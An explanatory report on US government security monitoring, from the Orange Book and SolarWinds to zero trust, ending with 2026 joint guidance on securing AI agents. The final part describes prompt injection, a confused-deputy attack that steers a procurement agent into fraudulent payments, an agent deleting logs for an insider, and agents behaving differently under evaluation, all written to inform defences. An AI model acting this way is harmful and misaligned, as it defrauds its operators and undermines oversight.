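Voters can avoid this danger by marking their ballots by hand, with devices available for people who need them, such as blind voters. Georgia instead uses the devices for everyone who votes at a polling place. In May 2026, its scanners still counted votes from a QR code, which voters cannot read, and a 2024 law barred this for official counts after 1 July 2026, according to News From The States' *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026). A hand count of the printed names can reveal a code that disagrees with them, but not a ballot on which both are wrong.

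Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, argues that hand-marked ballots are the greater risk. His office's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (July 2026) reported on a check of 1,111,856 ballot images from the June runoff elections and attributed all the errors to hand-marked ballots. People do make stray and ambiguous marks, which printed ballots avoid. But the check compared images of the ballots with the count, so it would not have caught a device that legibly printed the wrong name.

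Colorado is less exposed to such a fault. *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (Brown, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of the state's voters used mail-in ballots, which most people fill in by hand at home.

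## US government networks, from one-time approval to zero trust

The US government used to examine a computer system, approve it, and then leave it largely unchecked for years. Since the 1980s it has moved in stages towards scanning its networks every few days or hours, and under a design called *zero trust* it now aims to check each request as it arrives. Election officials who doubt a voting machine can recount the paper ballots, but network defenders have no paper record of who read a secret file and must rely on other software to tell them. In 2020 and again in 2024, software meant to monitor the computers was itself the source of the trouble.

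### The Orange Book

In the late 1970s the Pentagon began grading the security of commercial computer products instead of paying contractors to build secure computers. Lipner (2015), who reviewed drafts of the grading standard and later ran Microsoft's secure development programme, recounts this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. The standard appeared in 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. People called it the Orange Book after the colour of its cover.

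Evaluators at the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, placed each product in one of seven classes. The last column of the table shows how many systems held each rating in late October 1990, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*.

| Class | What it required | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (the product had failed to reach a higher class) | not given |
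| C1 | Users log in and control who can use their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also logs what each user does | 13 |
| B1 | Files carry labels such as "secret", and the system stops people from reading above their clearance | 3 |
| B2 | The design follows a formal security policy, and the maker has searched for hidden ways to leak information | 2 |
| B3 | The security core is a true reference monitor, simple enough to analyse | 0 |
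| A1 | As B3, with formal mathematical analysis of the design | 1 |

From C2 upwards, the system had to log logins, file openings, deletions and administrators' actions. Each entry gave the date, time, user, type of event and whether it had succeeded, and the system had to protect the log from alteration. At B3, the system also had to watch for suspicious events building up. If they passed a threshold, it had to alert the security administrator immediately, and if they continued, take "the least disruptive action" to stop them.

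The Orange Book therefore called for monitoring, but only as a feature of the product. A C2 rating showed that the log worked but did not cover whether anyone read it. Only one of the 20 systems in the table had to have the B3 alarm. A rating also did not allow anyone to use the product for secret work. Officials still had to approve each installation separately, taking account of its surroundings.

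### Why the ratings came too late

Vendors typically took three to six years to develop and release a product. Evaluation came late in that cycle, so newer technology had often replaced the product by the time it was rated. By 1990 the center was finishing about five evaluations a year, partly because many of its evaluators had little experience with complex systems. The National Academies give the example of a secure database that Sybase released in February 1990 after five years of work. The Air Force was going to use it for a year before any official verdict.

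A rating also covered only the exact version the evaluators had examined. Hammer (1989), in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program*, writes that vendors often released a new version every few months. If a vendor released one every four months and an evaluation took two years, the rated version would be six releases old when the rating came out.

The center's remedy was an early form of continuous verification. An employee of the vendor, trained by the center, analysed how every change to the product affected security and kept records. The center reviewed the records, made site visits at irregular intervals, and extended the rating to each new version. This process was faster but less independent, because the vendor now did much of the checking. The center allowed it only for classes C1 to B1. A product rated B2 or higher needed a new evaluation for every version, so buyers with the most sensitive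 data had the most difficulty getting a current product.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), which contains the National Academies chapter, found that none of the rated computers included network software in the evaluated product. Anyone who connected one to a network had to add software that nobody had evaluated, which might void the computer's evaluation.

A 1987 policy known as "C2 by '92" required agencies to buy C2 systems for national security information. Evaluations rose to 17 in 1994, and Lipner's yearly figures total 76 between 1984 and 1998. But when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, the evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. Lipner, who worked for vendors, may be too harsh on the evaluators. However, the American body that inherited their work reached a similar view in 2014, deciding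 that broad evaluations of operating systems added too little security to justify their cost. The Orange Book may have helped make logs and access controls standard, though Lipner thinks vendors might have added them anyway.

### Ken Thompson's compiler

Evaluators of the higher classes studied a product's source code, the text that programmers write. A computer doesn't run that text. It runs machine instructions, which another program, a *compiler*, produces from the source code. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could exploit the difference. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes the trick in stages:

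1. The attacker alters the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the Unix login program. When it translates that program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this. The attacker therefore adds a second alteration, which recognises the source code of the compiler itself and inserts both alterations into the new compiler.
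3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both alterations from the source code.
4. The source code of both programs is now clean. Yet every new compiler made with the official one contains both alterations, and every login program it produces accepts the secret password.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect people from code they can't trust. He suggested that trusting the people who wrote the code may be more important.

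This is slightly too pessimistic, because a second compiler can provide independent evidence. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a test called *diverse double-compiling*. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been altered, using it to compile its own source code should produce a file that is identical bit for bit. A difference is a reason to investigate. The test cannot detect an alteration that both compilers contain, and it works only if compiling the same source code twice always gives the same result.

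### Searching the logs for intruders

Approval before use can't stop someone who later steals a password. James Anderson, whose panel had proposed the reference monitor, addressed this problem in *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980). His client collected logs along with its billing data and produced weekly or monthly reports, most of which went to the data-processing staff. Anderson proposed a program that would learn what was normal for each user and automatically report exceptions to security officers.

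He distinguished three kinds of insider:

- A *masquerader* uses someone else's password. This should show up as extra activity, perhaps at odd hours or in unusual volumes.
- A *legitimate user* who abuses real permissions is harder to find. No statistical method would catch an employee who prints a few Snoopy calendars or copies two extra records.
- A *clandestine user* takes control of the machine and switches off the logging. In the logs, this person is "the little man who isn't there".

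James P. Anderson Co. suggested two defenses against a clandestine user. The first was to continually compare the running operating system with a reference copy. The second was to have each major part of the machine keep its own log, preferably on a small separate computer, so that an intruder would have to subvert all of them. The drawback is that someone has to collect and compare all those logs.

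Dorothy Denning turned the idea of normal behaviour into a general model in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. *A Historical Perspective* calls it the seminal work in the field and dates it to 1986, though the journal version appeared in 1987. One of her tests keeps the mean and standard deviation of some measure of a user's activity, such as files read per day, and treats a new value as abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. If an employee reads 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and *d* is 4, then reading more than 80 files in a day raises an alarm.

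Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/*d*² of values lie that far out, whatever pattern they follow. For *d* = 4, that is 1 in 16. If the values follow a bell curve, the figure is about 1 in 16,000. On a network with 70,000 users and one measurement each per day, the bell curve implies between four and five false alarms a day, but Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 4,375. Human behaviour is seldom as regular as a bell curve, so false alarms and the base-rate problem have troubled these systems from the start. A patient intruder can also read 60 files a day without ever raising an alarm.

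Denning's model grew out of a project at the research institute SRI. Starting in 1985, SRI used US Navy funding to build a prototype that combined statistical profiles with rules describing known kinds of attack. Most government offices still relied on approval before use.

### Three-yearly reviews

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required approval for every federal system. *Certification & Accreditation Services*, an archived government page, defines certification as a thorough evaluation of a system's safeguards and accreditation as a senior official's formal decision to let the system operate. Agencies had to do both before a system went into use and again every three years.

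The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reports that the State Department assigned 155 people to its first round, which lasted from May 2003 to September 2004. About 80 stayed on afterwards. The official in charge conceded that people could see the documentation as a paperwork exercise. By 2009 the department had produced 95,000 pages of reports at about $1,400 a page, or $130 million over six years. John Streufert, its head of information security, told Route Fifty (2009) that much of the information was out of date by the time it was written.

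Even if a review every three years caught every fault, a fault would stay hidden for 18 months on average. Officials already knew they needed something faster. In June 2004 GAO noted that new NIST guidelines emphasised continuous monitoring, but agencies still had to produce the reports.

### Daily scores at the State Department

Under Streufert, the State Department built a system called iPost, which collected data from automatic scans and gave each site a risk score. Missing patches, weak settings and other known problems added points, and each part of the department received a letter grade. Security officials could raise the weight of a flaw that worried them, so managers who wanted a good grade had to fix it first. FedTech (2012) reports that the programme monitored more than 100,000 systems and quotes a claim that it had reduced risk by a factor of ten.

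The score fell by a factor of ten, but how much safer that made the computers depends on the attacker. Suppose that 30 of a site's 100 computers lack a critical patch, and the managers cut that to 3. An attacker who tries ten computers at random had a 98% chance of finding a vulnerable one, and now has a 27% chance. That is an improvement, though less than tenfold, and an attacker who can try all 100 computers still gets in.

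GAO's *Information Security* (2011) found large gaps in iPost. iPost covered only Windows computers and left out some kinds of security control, and the State Department had not documented how it ranked the risks, according to Route Fifty's *State at odds with GAO over its pioneering security system* (2011). Some scans did not run on schedule and others produced false positives. Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011) reports that one supplier had failed to update its scanner to find the latest common flaws, and that tools from different suppliers gave different scores.

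Missing data can make a score look better. If each missing patch in the example is worth 10 points, the site starts with an average of 3 points per computer. If the scanner then misses half of the computers and the program treats them as clean, the average drops to 1.5 without anyone fixing anything. The department relied on users to report errors in the data, according to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *GAO, State Clash Over Infosec Documentation*. Managers have much less reason to report an error that raises their grade than one that lowers it.

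The department's chief financial officer replied that securing every area at once, as the auditors seemed to want, was "impossible and impracticable". He had a point, since daily scores gave managers something to fix each morning, which a three-year-old binder could not do. But the auditors were right that a score covering only some computers and risks couldn't show whether the whole department was secure. In 2023 GAO found that the department was still using 23,689 pieces of hardware that had reached the end of their life, and that some of its operating systems had reached theirs more than 13 years earlier.

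### Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation

The White House made continuous monitoring one of three government-wide priorities for cybersecurity in fiscal year 2011. In September 2011, NIST published its guide, Special Publication 800-137. The guide defines "continuous" as often enough to support decisions about risk. An agency might check firewall settings every hour and written policies once a year, and both would count as continuous. The definition is sensible because some things change faster than others, but it lets each agency decide how much delay it can accept.

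The Department of Homeland Security then set up the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme to spread the approach. It supplies agencies with scanning tools and dashboards. The tools first identify the devices and software on a network, then the people with access. Later, they track network activity and how well the agency protects its data. Summaries go to a central dashboard, so officials can see, for instance, how many agencies still have a newly discovered flaw.

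In August 2020, GAO reported on how three agencies were using CDM. All three said it had improved their knowledge of their networks, but none had implemented all of the program's key requirements. The tools did not count hardware accurately, partly because the contractors who installed them had not always supplied unique device identifiers. The agencies also did not consistently compare their settings with the federal benchmarks.

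Every later check depends on an accurate count of devices. Suppose an agency has 10,000 devices, but its tools have recorded only about 9,500 of them. If it has patched 99% of the devices on its list, its dashboard shows 99%, but it has 95 unpatched devices that it knows about and perhaps 500 more that it doesn't.

### SolarWinds

A few months after GAO's report, the government learned that all these checks had missed a much larger problem. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their networks. Intruders had broken into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

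They planted a program there that waited until the company's software began compiling Orion's source code. It then replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor and restored the original afterwards. As in Thompson's attack, a programmer who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the result and, from March 2020, sent it to customers as a normal update.

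Each of the usual checks had a reason to pass it:

- *The digital signature* was genuine. It showed that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since the company signed it, and both were true.
- *Vulnerability scanners* look for flaws that someone has already listed. An agency that installed the update promptly might even have scored better than one that put it off.
- *Trials before installation* could miss the backdoor, because it stayed inactive for up to two weeks.
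- *Network monitors*, such as the government's Einstein system, relied heavily on recognising known attacks. The backdoor used new internet addresses and disguised its messages as Orion's own traffic.

SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. In February 2021 the White House said that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, under 1% of those who had received the backdoor. Targeting so few of them helped keep the operation hidden for more than eight months.

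FireEye, a private security company, raised the alarm about the intrusion before any of the nine agencies did. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to approve logins to an employee's account, and when they asked the employee, he or she knew nothing about it. FireEye traced the intrusion to its own Orion server and told the public on 13 December 2020. The intruder had behaved like Anderson's masquerader, and the decisive evidence came from the employee, who was outside the compromised system.

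### One request under zero trust

Many of the victims had treated their internal networks as safe, so an intruder who got inside could move around fairly easily. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, had criticised this design in 2010 and popularised the name "zero trust" for the alternative. A zero-trust system does not accept a request just because it comes from inside the network. NIST described how to build one in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, in August 2020, four months before FireEye's announcement.

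Suppose that a State Department employee opens a visa file on an office laptop:

1. The request goes to a *policy enforcement point*, a gateway in front of the file. The gateway holds the request and can't approve it alone.
2. The gateway asks the *policy decision point*. This has two parts, a *policy engine* that decides and a *policy administrator* that carries out the decision.
3. The policy engine gathers evidence. Has the employee proved who she is, for instance with a smart card? Does CDM data show that the laptop belongs to the department and has its patches? Does her job require visa files? Has she just opened 500 others?
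4. The engine compares the evidence with the department's rules. It may demand that every condition is met, or it may add up a score and require a higher one for more sensitive files. It records its decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator tells the gateway to open a connection to this one file or application. The employee gets no general access to the network.
6. The gateway keeps watching the connection. If a scan finds malicious software on the laptop ten minutes later, the engine can withdraw permission and the gateway closes the connection.

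Together, the gateway and the decision point work much like a reference monitor for a whole organisation, except that their decisions also depend on changing evidence about the user and the device. Governments now recommend the same treatment for AI agents. Using changing evidence is a strength, but it also makes zero trust depend on the data that GAO found unreliable in 2020. The decision point may lock out an honest employee if the inventory omits their laptop, or let in an infected laptop that is wrongly listed as patched.

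Zero trust wouldn't have kept the SolarWinds backdoor out, because the update came from an approved supplier with a valid signature. But Orion had no need to contact unknown addresses on the internet, so a rule limiting it to the addresses it needed would probably have prevented the intruders from using the backdoor. Separate permissions for each system would also have slowed their movement through a network, although a monitoring program like Orion needs wide access to do its job.

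The intruders had another method that defeats a simple version of zero trust. At some victims, they stole the secret key the login system uses to sign *tokens*, the digital passes that prove someone has logged in. With the key, they could forge a token for any employee, and a policy engine that trusts the login system would accept it. Defenders can catch the forgery by comparing the tokens that applications accept with the login system's list of tokens it has issued, because a forged token will be missing from the list.

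The State Department faced a similar forgery in 2023, when Chinese hackers used a Microsoft signing key they had obtained to read government email. The department's analysts detected them that June, when an alert the analysts had written flagged unusual entries in the log of mailbox access. By then the hackers had taken about 60,000 of the department's emails. Many other customers could not have run the same check because Microsoft charged extra for that log at the time. After the attack, Microsoft agreed to provide the log more widely at no extra cost. Of the checks the department had adopted since 2003, the one that caught the hackers was searching logs for unusual activity, which James P. Anderson Co. had proposed in 1980.

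### When the monitor crashes the computer

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a security company that had helped SolarWinds investigate its break-in, accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and the Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public for the day.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of attack. It runs partly in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor other programs and intruders can't easily switch it off. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas an ordinary program can crash without affecting anything else.

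CrowdStrike regularly sent Falcon new files of detection rules. One type of rule had 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that supplied the values provided only 20. The mismatch had done no harm before because earlier rules accepted anything in the last field. The new file contained a rule that needed the missing value. Falcon tried to read it from a part of memory it wasn't allowed to use, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had checked the file with a validation program before release, but that program was also written as if 21 values would be supplied, so it missed the mismatch.

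CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many computers kept crashing at startup before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

Falcon is therefore a trusted system itself. Running in the kernel makes it hard to tamper with or bypass, as a reference monitor should be, but it is too large and its rules change too often for anyone to analyse it completely.

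Customers had been able to delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not the rule files. CrowdStrike has since begun to release those files in stages and given customers more control over them. The fault appeared immediately, so a delay of an hour or so after the first stage would have been enough to catch it. If that stage had reached 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Such a short delay would not have caught the SolarWinds backdoor, which stayed inactive for days. Staged release also means that the remaining computers wait longer for protection against a new attack.

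### Authorisation without an expiry date

The Pentagon has tried to adapt its approvals to how often software now changes. In February 2022 it set three conditions for a *continuous authorisation to operate*. The team responsible for a system must monitor its safeguards continually, be able to respond to attacks in real time, and build its software through a secure and approved process. A team that meets these conditions can release new versions without seeking approval each time. The approving official approves the way the team works, much as the National Computer Security Center did in 1989 when it extended ratings to new versions, but automatic tests can now examine each change within minutes.

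In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a broader replacement for its old approval process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It divides a system's life into five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Its ten principles include automation and continuous monitoring. Officials complained that the old process relied too much on fixed checklists and manual work. Streufert had made a similar complaint about the State Department's reports 16 years earlier.

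Civilian agencies are making a similar change for cloud services. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves these services for government use, and companies have often spent a year or more preparing the documents. Its new version, FedRAMP 20x, which began in March 2025, asks companies to show that they meet a set of *key security indicators*, using automatic checks where possible. Where a company might once have written several pages on how it encrypts data, a program can now test the settings and report the result in a machine-readable format. The first pilot approvals came within months, which is good evidence that the process is faster but little evidence that the approved services are harder to attack. The companies also run many of the checks themselves, so an assessor has to confirm that the checks test what they are supposed to.

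The Pentagon has told its organisations to complete 91 zero trust activities by the end of September 2027. In January 2026 the NSA began publishing guidelines for carrying them out. Organisations start with a discovery phase, in which they identify their data, applications, devices and users. In two further phases, they put the basic controls in place and connect them. This order makes sense given GAO's findings on CDM, because a policy engine can't evaluate a device that is missing from the inventory.

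Completing an activity shows only that a control exists. Testers who try to get past the control provide better evidence that it works. The Navy's cloud office system, Flank Speed, has been through such tests, and in 2024 Pentagon officials said it had reached the target level of zero trust. But one well-run cloud system is easier to bring to that level than the decades-old equipment on many bases and ships. As with James Anderson's tiger teams, a failed attack also does little to prove that a system is secure.

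## The 2026 joint guidance on AI agents in government and critical infrastructure

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint advice on AI agents. They recommend giving agents only low-risk work and checking each request an agent makes. In one hypothetical example, an intruder uses a procurement agent to approve payments. The advice is voluntary, but US government departments must also follow binding rules on monitoring AI. Auditors have begun to report how well the departments follow those rules.

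*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* appeared on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of these five countries.

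### Why agents are hard to check

An ordinary payment program follows rules that a programmer wrote. An auditor can read the rules, and the same invoice always produces the same result. An agent relies on a large language model, which chooses each action by interpreting text.

The same instruction can lead an agent to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and depends on what else the model has read. This makes testing an agent before deployment less informative. If an agent mishandles one invoice in 200 at random, it has a 61% chance of handling all 100 invoices in a test correctly. The agencies warn that agents may also behave differently during an evaluation than in normal use.

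Agents can delegate work to other agents, or create new ones, without their operators noticing. If one agent plans a purchase, a second looks up the supplier and a third pays, it may be hard to tell which of them caused a wrong payment.

Logs of this activity are long, repetitive and loosely structured. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to process an invoice, and each step adds 500 words to what the model has to read. If the log saves everything the model reads at every step, it holds 637,500 words for one invoice, of which only 25,000 are new. At 2,000 invoices a day, the new text alone comes to 50 million words daily.

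People also can't keep up with the agent. At three minutes per invoice, checking all 2,000 would take 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 full-time staff.

Finally, in a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides commands in a document or email that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

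### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the following attack:

1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It checks these permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.
2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.
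3. An intruder takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses.
4. By sending carefully worded requests, the intruder gets the agent to use its permissions on the intruder's behalf.
5. The intruder changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm.
6. The logs show a trusted agent doing what it had permission to do, which delays discovery.

Security engineers call an agent in this position a *confused deputy*, because it has authority that the intruder lacks and uses it on the intruder's behalf. The logs in the example accurately record that the agent approved the payments, and an auditor who looked up its permissions would find that it was allowed to.

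The agencies recommend controls that apply to every stage of this attack. To illustrate them, suppose the low-risk tool converts currencies and the intruder wants the organisation to pay $90,000 into a new bank account.

### Identity and the register of agents

Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, usually a secret key that it uses to sign its requests. Other systems can verify the signature without knowing the key. The currency converter cannot sign as the procurement agent, so if it sends a payment request directly, the finance system rejects the request.

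An intruder who steals the agent's key can still sign as the agent. The agencies therefore recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, which limits how long a stolen credential is useful. But signatures don't help if the converter returns a hidden instruction along with the exchange rate and the agent follows it, because the agent then signs the payment request itself.

The agencies also want organisations to keep a registry of approved agents and periodically compare it with the agents that are running. A daily comparison would miss most short-lived agents, since one that runs for ten minutes has only a 0.7% chance of being active at the time. The agencies also recommend refusing access to any agent or key missing from the registry, which handles short-lived agents better because it applies to every request. The periodic comparison is still useful for finding forgotten agents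 that have permissions.

### Permission for each request

A central decision point should check each request when the agent makes it, as in a zero-trust network, instead of relying on permissions granted at the start. The procurement agent would have only the permissions it needs. It could read contracts but not change them, and could pay only the bank accounts named in them. The intruder's $90,000 payment would fail because no contract names the new account.

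This control is probably the most valuable on the list because it works even if the agent has been completely fooled. But it allows anything within the rules. For example, a false invoice in a real supplier's name, for an amount the contract permits, would pass if the intruder also controlled the supplier's account.

The decision point also needs to check who made a request. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent has permission to delete the logs, so it deletes them. If the decision point required both the person and the agent to have permission, it would refuse the deletion. This rule is harder to apply when an agent starts a task on its own schedule, because there may be no person whose permissions the system can check.

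### What attestation proves

A signature shows which agent sent a request, but not whether someone has altered the agent's software. The agencies recommend attestation to check this. A common method has four steps:

1. As each program loads, the machine calculates a short fingerprint of it, called a *hash*, and records it in a security chip. Any change to the program changes the hash.
2. The system that wants proof sends the chip a new random number.
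3. The chip signs the number and the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new, an intruder can't reuse an old answer.
4. The system compares the hashes with those of the approved versions.

Whether this reveals the attack depends on how the intruder took over the currency converter:

| Intruder's method | Does attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Replaces the converter's program with another | Yes, if the attestation covers the converter |
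| Gets the supplier to distribute an altered version, as at SolarWinds | No, because the altered version is the approved one |
| Logs in to the converter with a stolen password | No, because the program hasn't changed |
| Hides an instruction in the data that the converter returns | No, because the program hasn't changed |

The hashes can cover the AI model too. But attestation proves only which code and model are running, and the same model may reject a false invoice one day and approve it the next. Many organisations also use a model that runs on a supplier's computers. Unless the supplier provides attestation too, these organisations can attest their own machines but not the model that makes the decisions.

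### Logs that the agent cannot write to

The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs. A gateway between the agent and the finance system can record each request instead. The agencies also recommend that any request to delete logs wait until a person approves it, which would have stopped the insider who wanted the firewall logs deleted.

To expose the procurement fraud, a log would have to show what led to each action. Making it tamper-proof would not be enough, since the original log was already accurate. The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved, and who granted each delegated permission. An auditor could then see that the $90,000 payment followed a reply from the currency converter, which has no role in proposing payments.

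The guidance also recommends monitoring the agent's internal reasoning. This reasoning is weaker evidence than the gateway's record because the model produces it. Still, if an agent writes that it will check an exchange rate and its next action is to change a contract, the mismatch is a good reason to investigate.

### Monitors that share faults

The agencies suggest using several independent monitoring systems and comparing their findings with the agent's reports and the system logs. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and having agents check one another's output.

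Shared faults would reduce the benefit, as with any set of checks. Suppose each of three AI monitors misses 10% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the 2,000 harmless invoices a day. The table compares three rules for raising an alarm. The third column assumes that half of each monitor's misses have a cause common to all three, such as a false invoice worded to fool the model they are all built on.

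| Alarm rule | Harmful actions missed, independent errors | Harmful actions missed, half of misses shared | False alarms a day, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 10% | 20 |
| Any of the three | 0.1% | 5% | 59 |
| At least two of the three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.6 |

An intruder would also choose the kind of action that all three monitors miss.

The agencies don't explain how to tell whether monitors are independent. Using models from different developers may help, but those models could have learned from much of the same text. Adding a check that involves no AI is safer. For example, accountants already compare an invoice with the purchase order and with the warehouse's record of what arrived. The procurement agent might be able to alter the order, but if it can't write to the warehouse's record, an invoice for goods that never arrived won't match that record,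 however persuasive its wording.

### Which actions need human approval

The agencies say a person should approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records or resetting systems, before an agent carries them out. They also say the designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could classify a harmful action as routine.

Having staff approve all 2,000 invoices would defeat the purpose of using an agent. If only payments above $10,000 need approval, and these make up 5% of the total, staff review 100, which takes five hours a day. But the intruder can then avoid review by splitting the $90,000 into ten payments of $9,000. To prevent this, the organisation could apply the limit to the total paid to each account in a month and require approval for the first payment to any new account.

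Like Patriot's crews, a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice has no independent evidence. Calling the supplier on a number from an old, trusted record would give much better evidence.

### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting an agent with little access and giving it more independence as evidence accumulates. If it fails, the organisation should reduce its access.

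Justifying more independence for an agent takes a lot of evidence. An agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong has about a 5% chance of making 300 without an error, so 300 correct payments are fairly good evidence that its error rate is below 1%. But at 2,000 invoices a day, a 1% error rate would mean 20 wrong payments a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, staff would need to check about 30,000 payments and find no errors, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each. A new version of the model may behave differently, so staff would have to repeat much of this work after an update.

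30,000 correct payments are little evidence of how the agent would behave under attack, because perhaps none of those invoices contained a hidden instruction. The agencies therefore also recommend *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. They propose trust scores as well, which fall when an agent does something unusual. In their procurement example, the agent might have had an excellent score until the day of the attack, so a high score should never exempt an agent from other checks.

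Withdrawing autonomy should take much less evidence than granting it. Pausing an agent that is working properly delays some payments, while leaving a compromised one running could do far more harm. The agencies recommend restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. An intruder could exploit this by provoking false alarms to stop the agent, so the organisation needs staff who can still process invoices without it.

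### Low-risk tasks and mission-critical work

The introduction to the joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But its opening sentence says agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". CISA (2026) also described them as increasingly part of mission-critical environments when it announced the guidance.

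The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because one describes what organisations do and the other what they should do. A low-risk task can also support critical work; for example, an agent at a power company might summarise maintenance reports for engineers who still read the originals. But many of the recommended controls make sense only for riskier uses. The agencies propose that several agents approve "moderate stakes" actions, and that a person also approve "high stakes" ones. An organisation that kept agents to low-risk tasks, as advised, would have few such actions to approve.

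The detailed controls are probably there because some organisations won't follow that advice, and those organisations need the most help. But a manager could treat a completed list as permission to use an agent for sensitive work. The agencies try to discourage this by telling organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that prioritises speed, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO examined ten of the Pentagon's uses of AI, some involving agents.

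Low risk is also hard to define. The intruder in the procurement example entered through a low-risk tool, and the harm came from the permissions of the agent that used it. An assessment should therefore cover everything the agent could do if an intruder controlled it, as well as its intended task. An agent that schedules meetings is low-risk if it can read only one person's calendar, but not if it can read everyone's.

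### Binding rules in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. His memo applies its strictest requirements to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, critical infrastructure or access to government services. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

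Agencies must test such systems before use and keep monitoring them afterwards. The monitoring must be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in its data or how people use it. It includes periodic human review "where feasible", but the memo sets no minimum frequency.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they met the requirements. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. This makes the rule stronger than the joint guidance, but it has several exceptions:

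- It doesn't cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements.
- Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must reconsider the waiver every year and report it to OMB.

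The procurement agent might fall outside the high-impact rules because a decision to pay for office furniture doesn't obviously affect anyone's rights or safety. But an intruder who controlled the agent could steal a lot of money. The memo classifies AI by the effects of its decisions, while the joint guidance focuses more on what an intruder could do with the agent's permissions.

### Standards and European law

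Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. NIST set up an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote American leadership in international standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. It first asked for comments on agent security by 9 March 2026 and on agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned meetings about obstacles to adopting AI in finance, health care and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Common identity standards would make a registry of agents more useful, because an organisation could then recognise a supplier's agents as reliably as its own.

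The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of *high-risk* systems, including some that control the safety of critical infrastructure. Suppliers must keep collecting information on how a system performs after sale, and organisations that use it must monitor its operation and tell the supplier about serious problems. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

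These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards before they had to comply. That is a fair reason, since "monitor" could mean almost anything without a standard, but many systems will run for more than a year before the duties apply.

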